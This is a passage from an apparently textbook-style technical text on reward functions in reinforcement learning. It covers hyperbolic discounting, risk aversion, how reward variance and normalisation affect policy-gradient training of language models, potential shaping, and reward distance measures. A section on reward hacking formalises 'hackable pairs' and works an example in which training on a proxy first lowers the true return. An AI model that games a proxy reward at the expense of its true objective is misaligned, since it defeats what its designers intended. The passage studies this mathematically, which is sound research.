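### People who change their minds

The discounting so far has been exponential, meaning that each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study what an observer can infer about such agents' rewards from their behaviour.

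In their example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. Going home at any point gives 0 and ends the episode. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Only exponential discounting, where the weights are powers of γ, always avoids such reversals.

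A person who discounts hyperbolically therefore has no single best policy, and Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of agent. A resolute agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent makes a new plan at every step and doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would change its mind, so it goes home without buying anything. The three-step planner in the corridor is also a naïve agent, one that gives no weight to rewards after the third step.

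For each kind of agent, we can construct another reward function that produces the same behaviour:

| Agent | Behaviour | Alternative rewards for buying, exercising and enjoying | Best plan under the alternative with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buy, exercise | −1, 24, −30 | Go home |
| Naïve | Buy, go home | 1, −2, 2 | Buy, go home |
| Sophisticated | Go home | −1, −2, 2 | Go home |

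Under the original rewards, the best plan with γ = 0.9 is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9. None of the alternatives leads to that plan. Someone who buys a membership and never uses it may be a naïve agent who intended to exercise, or may just like buying memberships.

Observing an agent's mistakes wouldn't help distinguish these reward functions, because they preserve the differences in value between actions as the agent calculates them. Even a Boltzmann version of each agent, which makes worse mistakes less often, behaves identically under both. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions are indistinguishable in this way if and only if the agent's own Q-values under them differ by the same amount Φ(s) for all actions in a state. Their result covers naïve and sophisticated agents in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

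With exponential discounting, this condition reduces to potential shaping once we average rewards over next states. With other discounting there is no simple formula, but we can choose any Φ and calculate the new rewards backwards from the end of the episode. The result depends on the kind of agent, so in the table the naïve and sophisticated agents have the same alternative rewards for exercising and enjoying but need different ones for buying. Skalse and Abate have no complete description for resolute agents, because a resolute agent's values depend on the time as well as the state, and a reward function that ignores time can't always produce the required shifts.

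They also prove that the ambiguity is rarely harmless when someone uses the inferred reward with a different discount function. If the observed agent gives a reward one step away a weight d(1) that differs from γ, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in that agent but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with γ. This holds for all three kinds of agent in any such environment where the agent can influence its chance of entering at least one state that doesn't end the episode. The proof adds some number x to the reward for entering a suitable state and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel under the observed agent's discounting but not under exponential discounting with γ. If the weights first differ at a later step, a similar result holds, but only for some environments.

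The observer in these theorems knows exactly how the agent discounts, so a better model of the agent wouldn't remove the ambiguity. For the naïve agent, the problem remains even if we don't use exponential discounting to judge the person's interests. Suppose a helper wants the person to carry out the plan that was best at the start, as judged by the person's own hyperbolic weights. That plan is to buy the membership and exercise under the original rewards, but to buy it and go home under the alternative. The person's behaviour doesn't show which plan the helper should support.

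### Aversion to risk

Suppose the delivery robot can either try to drive across ice, which succeeds with probability 0.75, or stay put for a guaranteed reward of 5. Both choices end the episode. The table gives three reward functions for driving, which differ only by successor redistribution. A risk-averse robot maximises the expected square root of its return, so it prefers a guaranteed reward to a gamble with the same average. It values staying at √5 ≈ 2.24.

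| Reward for arriving / failing | Average | Standard deviation | Expected square root | Risk-averse choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | 6 | 3.46 | 2.12 | Stay |
| 4 / 12 | 6 | 3.46 | 2.37 | Drive |
| 6 / 6 | 6 | 0 | 2.45 | Drive |

A risk-neutral robot drives in all three cases because 6 is more than 5. The risk-averse robot stays under the first reward function and drives under the others. The first two have the same average and standard deviation, so a robot that only penalised variance would treat them alike. Taking the square root gives them different values because the first carries a one-in-four chance of getting nothing.

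Potential shaping is safer than redistribution here. If the potential is zero at the start, shaping leaves the return of every complete path unchanged, and therefore the probability of each possible return. Positive scaling can still change the agent's choice. Suppose a robot maximises its average return minus 0.05 times the variance. Under 8 / 0, driving is worth 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 and the robot drives. If we multiply all the rewards by ten, driving is worth 60 − 60 = 0 and staying is worth 50, so the robot stays.

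Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, study this kind of redistribution with the example of a small shop. The shop can hold two units and trades for two days. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, each sale brings in 8, and each unit left at the end is worth 1. Customers want no units, one or two with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The true reward depends on how many units the shop sells. A simplified version gives each order its average reward instead. Both versions have the same optimal policy for maximizing the expected total reward, which is to order two units when the shop is empty and none otherwise.

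If the owner instead wants to maximize the chance of making at least 7.5, the best achievable chance is 0.6875 under the true reward and 0.25 under the averaged one. Ordering two units on the first day costs 8 and brings in 8 on average, so the averaged reward is 0 however many the shop sells. Under the averaged reward, a first day without sales therefore looks like good luck, because the shop still has two units for the second day, when in fact it has lost 8. Under the true reward, the new goal also changes the owner's best policy. If the shop sells both units on the first day, it has made 8 and should stop ordering, whereas the policy that earns the most on average would restock.

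Standard Q-learning does this averaging implicitly, as Ma and Yu (2018) point out in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. In a longer-running version of the shop, they estimated the probability that the return would fall below each possible level. With averaged rewards, the estimates were off by up to 0.145. Attaching the rewards to auxiliary states that record the last transition, the method mentioned earlier for task designers, reduced the largest error to about 0.012. This method needs many more states. Distributional reinforcement learning, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, learns the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average.

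An observer who assumes that a risk-averse agent is risk-neutral can infer the wrong reward. Someone who chooses a sure reward of 5 over driving, which yields either 8 or 0, would appear to value driving at less than 5 on average. But in a single choice like this, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its reward behaves like a risk-neutral agent with rewards of √8, 0 and √5, so the observer can't separate the rewards from the attitude to risk using behaviour alone.

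Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, represent the agent's attitude to risk by a utility function that the observer learns. They find that demonstrations only partly determine this function and that watching the agent in several environments helps. For example, suppose we know the rewards and set the utility of 0 to 0 and the utility of 8 to 1. If the agent refuses to drive when the chance of success is 0.75, we learn only that its utility for 5 is at least 0.75. If we also watch it on less and less slippery ice, where success is more likely, we can find the chance of success above which it drives, which equals its utility for 5. For the square-root agent, this is √(5/8) ≈ 0.79.

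## Training that stops before the optimum

If training ran for long enough and never got stuck, it would end at an optimal policy for its reward function. Real training stops earlier, so the resulting policy also depends on the path training takes and how fast it progresses. Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can lead to different paths and different speeds.

### How a reward moves a policy

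Developers usually train language models on rewards with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. The simplest case is a tabular softmax policy for a single choice. It stores a number θₐ for each action and chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(θₐ). As in the earlier calculation for a mixture of fixed policies, training changes each θₐ at the rate

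π(a)(R(a) − J)

An action with an above-average reward therefore gains ground, but slowly if the policy rarely takes it. With exact gradients and very small steps, the expected return rises at the rate

Σ π(a)²(R(a) − J)²

Since π(a)² ≤ π(a), this rate is at most Σ π(a)(R(a) − J)², the variance of the reward under the current policy. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled actions. So if a reward function gives nearly equal rewards to the actions the policy currently takes, the policy can only improve slowly, even if the rewards for other actions differ widely.

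Suppose an agent in the three-action example starts by choosing A, B and C equally often. The reward variance is 2/3 under R1 = (2, 1, 0) and R2 = (2, 0, 1), and 100 times as large under R3 = (20, 10, 0). Training on R3 follows the same path as training on R1, but ten times as fast. In any environment, two reward functions with the same policy order produce the same path, because one expected return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Their exact gradients therefore point in the same direction, and a different learning rate can offset the difference in speed.

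From this starting point, training on R1 and R2 raises the probability of A equally fast, but the probabilities of B and C differ. If training stops when A's probability is about 0.64, the agent trained on R1 chooses B with a probability of about 0.23 and C with about 0.13, while for the agent trained on R2 these two numbers are swapped. The difference disappears only as A's probability approaches 1.

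### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the proportion of pairs of responses that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that accuracy isn't enough to predict how well training will go. Unlike accuracy, reward variance depends on how far apart the rewards are and which responses the language model currently produces.

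Their first theorem gives a lower bound on training time. Let V be the reward variance of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount is at least

C × V^(−1/3)

The factor C depends on the chosen amount, the maximum length of a response, the weight of the KL penalty, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If V is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. The bound applies to any reward used to measure progress, including the true one. Researchers already knew that low variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by proving that the higher derivatives are also small.

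For tabular policies, the paper's bound grows faster, as V^(−1/2). This matches the effect of dividing all rewards by 1,000, which reduces the variance by a factor of a million and makes training without a KL penalty take 1,000 times as long.

*MMR1* (2025) proves a bound in the other direction for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The expected improvement on a prompt is at least the prompt's reward variance multiplied by a factor that depends on the model.

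The second theorem compares two reward models for a tabular policy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given increase in true reward takes arbitrarily long. There is also a very inaccurate reward model with which the same increase takes a time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of one particular good response. The inaccurate model gives this response a high reward and ranks all the others in the wrong order. Its accuracy is at most 2/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible responses, so with 1,000 possible responses it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

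R2 is a small example of such a model. If R1 is the true reward, R2 ranks A correctly against B and C but reverses B and C, so its accuracy is 2/3, which is 2/|Y| for three actions. The rewards (0.002, 0.001, 0) are perfectly accurate. But if the agent starts by choosing all actions equally often, training on R2 raises A to any given probability 1,000 times sooner than training on those rewards.

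Multiplying the small rewards by 1,000 would fix this case. But a perfectly accurate reward model can also give nearly equal rewards to all the responses the starting policy usually produces and a much higher reward to one it almost never produces. The rewards then cover a wide range, but their variance is tiny under that starting policy and could be high under a different one. Razin and colleagues prove that for some pairs of reward models, which one leads to faster training depends on the starting policy, even when all the starting policies have the same expected true reward.

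At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful. The theorem is also about how long training takes to reach a given improvement, not the final result. The response that the inaccurate model scores highest may not be the best one.

### Experiments with language models

Collecting human judgements is expensive, so Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. The training sets differed in how many prompts had responses from the language model itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

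They built a sixth reward model from the true reward by multiplying the rewards for half the prompts by 0.001. This doesn't change the ranking of responses to any prompt, so the sixth model has perfect accuracy and the same optimal policies as the true reward. But it orders policies differently, because an improvement on the scaled-down half of the prompts now counts for a thousandth as much.

The researchers trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. Before training, they divided each reward model's outputs by the standard deviation of its outputs over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts.

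| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |

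The shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the learned models lost this advantage as the true reward levelled off and sometimes fell. The accurate rewards also kept the language model closer to its starting point for any given level of true reward.

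After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the increase in the training reward and 0.834 with the increase in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation with the increase in the true reward, at 0.940. These figures come from only six reward models. The correlation between variance and true reward was between 0.26 and 0.41 in three variations with a smaller language model, and 0.28 under a different normalisation. The average of variance and accuracy remained a good predictor in three of these four cases, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.89. In the fourth, its correlation was 0.29, and the learned reward models all had similar variances.

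Another experiment used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the increase in true reward for three language models of about 1 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
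| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

Each language model did best with a different reward model, although the difference between the two best results for Pythia-1B is within the spread between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance in all three cases and produced the largest increase in its own reward. It was also the least accurate on the language models' own responses, so little of that increase carried over to the true reward. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another training algorithm, GRPO, the four results for Llama-3.2-1B were too close to tell which reward model was best.

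All the theorems assume exact gradients, and their comparisons between reward models also assume tabular policies. In practice, training estimates gradients from samples, and networks share parameters between responses. Estimating gradients from samples makes low reward variance harder to fix. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying the rewards by a constant and found the same trends, perhaps because this also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient.

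### When a good second-best gets in the way

High reward variance at the start of training doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the optimum quickly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the policy produces a good response much more often than the best one. The good response can then gain nearly all the probability and delay training.

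Their example has true rewards of 1 for the best response (A), 0.8 for a mediocre one (B) and −1 for all others (C). Suppose a tabular policy starts with probabilities of 0.01 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.70 for C. The average reward is −0.46, so θ_A grows at the rate 0.01 × 1.46 ≈ 0.015 and θ_B at 0.29 × 1.26 ≈ 0.36. B soon has most of the probability. By then A is rare and its reward is only 0.2 above the average, so θ_A grows extremely slowly.

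If B instead gets a reward of −1 during training, A is the only response with an above-average reward, so training takes a different path to the same optimum.

In the table, one unit of training time corresponds to 100 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Reward for B in training | Initial reward variance | True return after 10 units | True return after 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.69 | about 0.7 | 0.79 |
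| −1 | 0.04 | about −0.4 | 0.97 |

The probability of A reaches one half after about 35 units with the false reward for B, but only after thousands with the true reward. The false reward is therefore better for a long run and much worse for a short one, although its initial variance is far lower. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in the time needed to approach the optimum can be arbitrarily large if A is rare enough at the start. Their proof also uses exact gradients and a simple softmax policy.

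The same problem arises when developers decide whether to reward partly correct answers. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward function gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. Following both instructions every time is optimal under either function. But when one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both reward functions tended to work well.

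All-or-nothing rewards, by contrast, give no guidance until the model produces a fully correct answer. In some of the paper's other experiments, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Shang and colleagues also tested whether a better accuracy measure could predict training results. Their measure ignores a ranking mistake if the wrongly preferred response still scores below the language model's current average, because training doesn't usually make such a response more likely. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this measure typically predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

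### Scale, spacing and ranking

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation removes differences in scale but keeps the relative spacing. If a language model gives three responses to a prompt, the rewards (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) both become (1.22, 0, −1.22) after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The rewards (2, 1.9, 0) rank the responses in the same order but become (0.76, 0.65, −1.41), so training raises the probability of the middle response almost as strongly as that of the best one.

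The size of the gradient also depends on which responses the standard deviation covers. Suppose two prompts have two equally likely responses each, with rewards of 11 and 9 for one prompt and −9 and −11 for the other. The offsets of 10 and −10 don't affect the exact gradient, because each is the same for both responses to its prompt. But they raise the overall standard deviation from 1 to about 10, so normalising over both prompts together makes the gradient about ten times smaller. In the experiment with Pythia-2.8B, the true reward had a variance of only 0.256 after normalisation because most of its variation was between prompts.

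GRPO avoids this by normalising rewards separately for each prompt, over the group of responses sampled for it. In principle, this would undo the shrinking of rewards on half the prompts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per group, only the sign of the difference between their rewards affects the update. All reward functions that rank responses the same way therefore give the same updates. With larger groups, the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also affect the updates.

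Normalising by group also magnifies differences that may mean nothing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved both quality and variety when a learned reward model gave noisy, closely spaced rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If only one response in a group contains an item that anyone named, that response gets the same normalised reward whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, there is no difference to magnify, so some developers filter out prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right, as *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains.

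Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can also change what training maximises. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. The standard deviation is then √(p(1 − p)). According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by it means that, for large groups, training maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. Both averages are highest when every answer is correct, but they can rank imperfect models differently. A model with success rates of 0.8 and 0.7 on two prompts has a higher average p than one with 0.99 and 0.5 (0.75 against 0.745), but a lower average of 2 arcsin √p (2.10 against 2.26).

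Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest, without training the language model. Only the ranking matters, so the rewards (2, 1, 0), (2, 1.9, 0) and (0.002, 0.001, 0) always select the same response. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for this method, though not necessarily for policy-gradient training.

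Reward functions that share an optimum can still give different results when they are used to select the best of n responses. If the language model produces A, B and C equally often and n is 2, selecting with R1 yields them with probabilities 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, while selecting with R2 swaps the probabilities of B and C. Measured by R1, the average reward is 1.44 when selecting with R1 and 1.22 when selecting with R2. The gap shrinks as n grows, because A is among the n responses with probability 1 − (2/3)ⁿ, which is 0.98 for n = 10.

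### Shaping as a change of speed

Potential shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same constant, so it has no effect on exact policy gradients. It can still greatly affect an agent that learns from individual steps.

Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. As the potential, they used an estimate of the optimal value, Φ₀ = −(distance to the goal)/0.8. On a 10 × 10 grid, the start is 18 steps from the goal, so Φ₀ is −22.5 there. Agents learned faster with either Φ₀ or half of Φ₀ than without shaping. Shaping also sped up learning in a harder version, where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order and the potential was an estimate of the remaining time based on the number of flags collected.

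Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what shaping does in such cases. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate by a fraction of the error

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

An agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first agent's error. In the second agent's error, the higher estimates for s' add γΦ(s'), and the higher estimate for s subtracts Φ(s). The errors are equal, so the first updates are the same, and by induction so are all later ones.

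The two agents also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, as greedy, epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann agents do, because Φ(s) raises all of those estimates equally. The result requires the same learning rate and the same sequence of experiences, and it extends to related methods such as Sarsa. Any benefit a Q-learning agent gets from shaping could therefore also come from better starting estimates. Once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough for its estimates to converge, the starting estimates no longer matter.

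Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where an agent has to find a goal. If the starting estimates are too low, the number of steps needed to reach the goal for the first time may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high and each action in a given state always has the same outcome, it grows only polynomially, because each result that falls short of its estimate leads the agent to try something else. A badly chosen potential can therefore make learning much slower even though it preserves the optimal policy.

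The gains were smaller in a more complex task. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run. They compared the basic reward with two ways of adding a reward for good posture. Direct shaping rewarded good posture at every step, while potential shaping rewarded improvements in posture. Potential shaping made learning only marginally faster. Its main advantage was that the result depended less on the size of the added rewards, so they were easier to tune.

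The training algorithm may explain part of this. Shaping lowers every return from a state s by Φ(s), and PPO, which Jeon and colleagues used, already subtracts a learned estimate of the state's value from each return. A potential that approximates this value therefore adds less. Jeon and colleagues also found training unstable with the correct discount factor of 0.99 in the shaping term, so they replaced it with 1. This removes the guarantee that the optimum stays the same, so the experiment wasn't a pure test of potential shaping.

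Wiewiora's equivalence also assumes that the agent can store the potential Φ in its starting estimates. An agent that keeps its estimates in a table can always do this, but one that lumps many states together may be unable to. Shaping can then give it information that no starting estimates could.

### Optima that the policy class excludes

A limited agent may also be unable to represent the optimal policy. Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number θ and chooses A, B and C with probabilities proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(−θ). The probability of A is then at most 1/3, so no amount of training leads to always choosing A. The best policies that remain are:

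| Reward function | A | B | C | Return under R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 or R3 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 1.15 |
| R2 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

A is best under both R1 and R2, but the agent trained on R2 earns only half as much reward, measured by R1, as the agent trained on R1. Training on R1 or R3 still leads to the same policy because both reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

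Two reward functions have the same best policies within every policy class exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. If they rank some pair of policies differently, their best policies differ within the class that contains only those two.

Training may never reach the optimum even if the policy class includes it. Shang and colleagues study policies that give each response a list of features and adjust the features' weights. If the best response and a mediocre one have opposing features, making the mediocre one more likely makes the best one less likely, which can keep training from ever reaching it. If their features are similar, learning the mediocre response can help training reach the best one.

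Training on samples can also exclude an action that the policy could represent. Suppose a language model produces A with a probability of one in a billion. A training run with a million samples has only about a 0.1% chance of including A, so the reward for A almost certainly has no influence. The model then learns as if A were unavailable, so training on R1 makes it choose B and training on R2 makes it choose C.

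## Reward hacking between rewards that share an optimum

Designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train an agent on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. In reward hacking, the agent earns more under the proxy and less under the true reward function. When both functions have the same optimal policies, an agent that perfectly maximises the proxy never does this, but an agent still in training can.

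### Hackable pairs

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions a hackable pair, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises one return and lowers the other. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which function is the proxy.

Two reward functions are unhackable if they order policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. In both cases, no switch between policies can raise the return under one reward function and lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are the only unhackable pairs when the policy set contains all policies, including those that randomise.

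The reason is that expected return is linear in the visit counts. Take a policy that chooses every action with positive probability. Its counts lie inside the polytope of possible counts, so small changes to the policy can move them a little way in any direction the polytope allows. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two reward functions after removing everything that adds the same amount to every policy's return, each scaled to length 1. If we move the counts in the direction r₁ − r₂, the two returns change in proportion to

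r₁ · (r₁ − r₂) = 1 − r₁ · r₂ and r₂ · (r₁ − r₂) = r₁ · r₂ − 1

The dot product of two different unit vectors is less than 1, so the first return rises and the second falls. This fails only if r₁ = r₂, in which case the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

In the three-action example, the rewards for actions A, B and C are R1 = (2, 1, 0) and R2 = (2, 0, 1). Moving 0.01 of probability from C to B raises the return under R1 by 0.01 and lowers the return under R2 by 0.01. The agent can make this change if it ever chooses C, even if it chooses A 99% of the time. R1 and R2 are therefore a hackable pair, although they have the same optimal policies. R1 and R3 = (20, 10, 0) are unhackable because they rank all policies in the same order.

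One might hope to avoid the problem by considering only good policies. Here are two that come within 0.2 of the best possible return, which is 2 under both reward functions:

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.92, 0, 0.08 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

The first policy is better under R1 and the second is better under R2. Halving the probabilities of B and C brings both policies closer to the optimum but doesn't change which is better under each reward. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that restricting attention to policies within any fixed distance ε > 0 of the best return, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't create new unhackable pairs. Nearly deterministic policies choose one action in each state with probability at least δ, for some fixed δ < 1.

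A policy within ε of the best return under R2 is within 2ε of the best return under R1, so staying near the optimum limits how much the agent can lose. But the factor of 2 is specific to these rewards. The reward (2, 0, 1.99) also makes A the only optimal choice, yet under it, always choosing C falls only 0.01 short of the best return. The same policy earns nothing under R1.

### A training run that makes things worse first

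Suppose the true reward function is R2, but a designer trains an agent on R1. The agent initially chooses A with probability 0.01, B with probability 0.19 and C with probability 0.80, so its expected return is 0.21 under R1 and 0.82 under R2.

With exact gradients and a tabular softmax policy, training changes each θₐ at the rate π(a)(R(a) − J), as in the previous section. The initial rates are 0.01 × 1.79 ≈ 0.018 for A, 0.19 × 0.79 ≈ 0.150 for B and 0.80 × (−0.21) = −0.168 for C. The first step therefore moves probability mostly from C to B. Initially, the return under R1 rises by 0.051 per unit of training time, and the return under R2 falls by 0.047.

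One unit again corresponds to 100 gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01:

| Training time | A | B | C | Return under R1 | Return under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| about 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

After about 100 units, A slowly begins to displace B, and both returns rise towards 2. The return under R2 takes roughly 200 units in all to get back above 0.82, so a designer who stops earlier ends up with a worse agent than the untrained one, even though perfect training would have produced the ideal agent.

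If the agent instead begins by choosing A, B and C equally often, training on R1 never lowers the return under R2. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They consider their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts disagreements that would hardly ever arise in training. For instance, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so a dishwashing reward that scores such a policy badly does little harm. They suggest that later work should weight each disagreement by how likely it is to arise in training.

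Skalse and colleagues argue that a reward for a narrow task and a reward for everything people care about almost never rank all policies alike, so the two form a hackable pair. They consider learned reward functions almost certainly hackable too, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before anyone relies on it.

### Choosing from a finite set of policies

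The theorem applies only when the set of policies has some volume, so that the agent can make small changes in every direction. If the agent can choose only from a finite list, more pairs of reward functions are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is a second reward function that orders the policies differently without reversing any strict comparison, and that doesn't give every policy the same return.

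For example, suppose the agent must always choose A, always choose B or always choose C. The reward function (1, 0, 0) makes B and C equally good, whereas R1 makes B better, but no switch between these three policies raises one return and lowers the other. If the agent can randomise, some switches do. Changing the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6, 0) lowers the return under (1, 0, 0) from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises it under R1 from 1 to 1.4. The exception doesn't apply to R1 and R2, because they rank always choosing B and always choosing C in opposite orders.

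Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean to show how easily such simplifications can become hackable. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot can't randomise, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more to the owner than one rewarded room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

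Training a neural network that outputs probabilities doesn't involve selecting from a short list of policies, so the exception directly covers few training runs. It matters more when someone only needs to pick one of a handful of finished policies.

### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Almost every pair of reward functions is hackable. Because hackability is a yes-or-no property, it doesn't measure how much harm a proxy could do, which a designer will usually want to know.

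An obvious way to evaluate a learned reward is to measure its prediction error on test data, but the result depends on which actions the data contain. Suppose R1 is the true reward and C makes up one in 10,000 test examples. A learned reward of (2, 1, 3) is wrong only about C, so its mean squared error is 9/10,000 = 0.0009. A perfect maximiser of this learned reward always chooses C and earns 0, the lowest possible return under R1. Skalse and colleagues, in the paper that introduced STARC, point out that optimising a reward function changes the distribution of situations, so accuracy on a fixed test set guarantees little. They also object to training an agent on the learned reward and scoring the result, because this takes a lot of computation and doesn't separate errors in the reward from failures of the training algorithm.

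Researchers have proposed distances that can be computed directly from reward functions. The best known are EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), by Gleave and colleagues (2020), DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), by Wulfe and colleagues (2022), and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Each converts both reward functions to a standard form to remove certain differences between them, then removes their scale and compares the results.

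| Distance | Differences it removes | Bounds on regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Potential shaping, positive scaling | Upper bound, relative to the size of the rewards |
| DARD | Potential shaping, positive scaling | None proved |
| STARC | Potential shaping, positive scaling, successor redistribution | Upper and lower, relative to the range of possible returns |

Unlike EPIC, DARD uses the transition dynamics, but rewards on impossible transitions can still affect it. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that follow each other in a loop whatever the agent does. Two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance there, although every policy gets zero reward under both.

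STARC is a family of distances that are zero exactly when two reward functions have the same policy order. In the game with the goal and the pit, the STARC distance between "reach the goal" and "press right" is 0 while pressing "right" leads to the goal. After someone swaps the controls, it is 1, if we scale the distance so that opposite policy orders are 1 apart. EPIC gives the same positive distance in both cases.

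One convenient standard version is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s')] − V^π(s)

for some fixed policy π, which is the advantage function of that policy. In the three-action example, take the policy that chooses all actions equally often. Its value is 1 under R1 and R2 and 10 under R3, so the three standard versions are (1, 0, −1), (1, −1, 0) and (10, 0, −10). Dividing each by its length gives

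- R1: (0.71, 0, −0.71)
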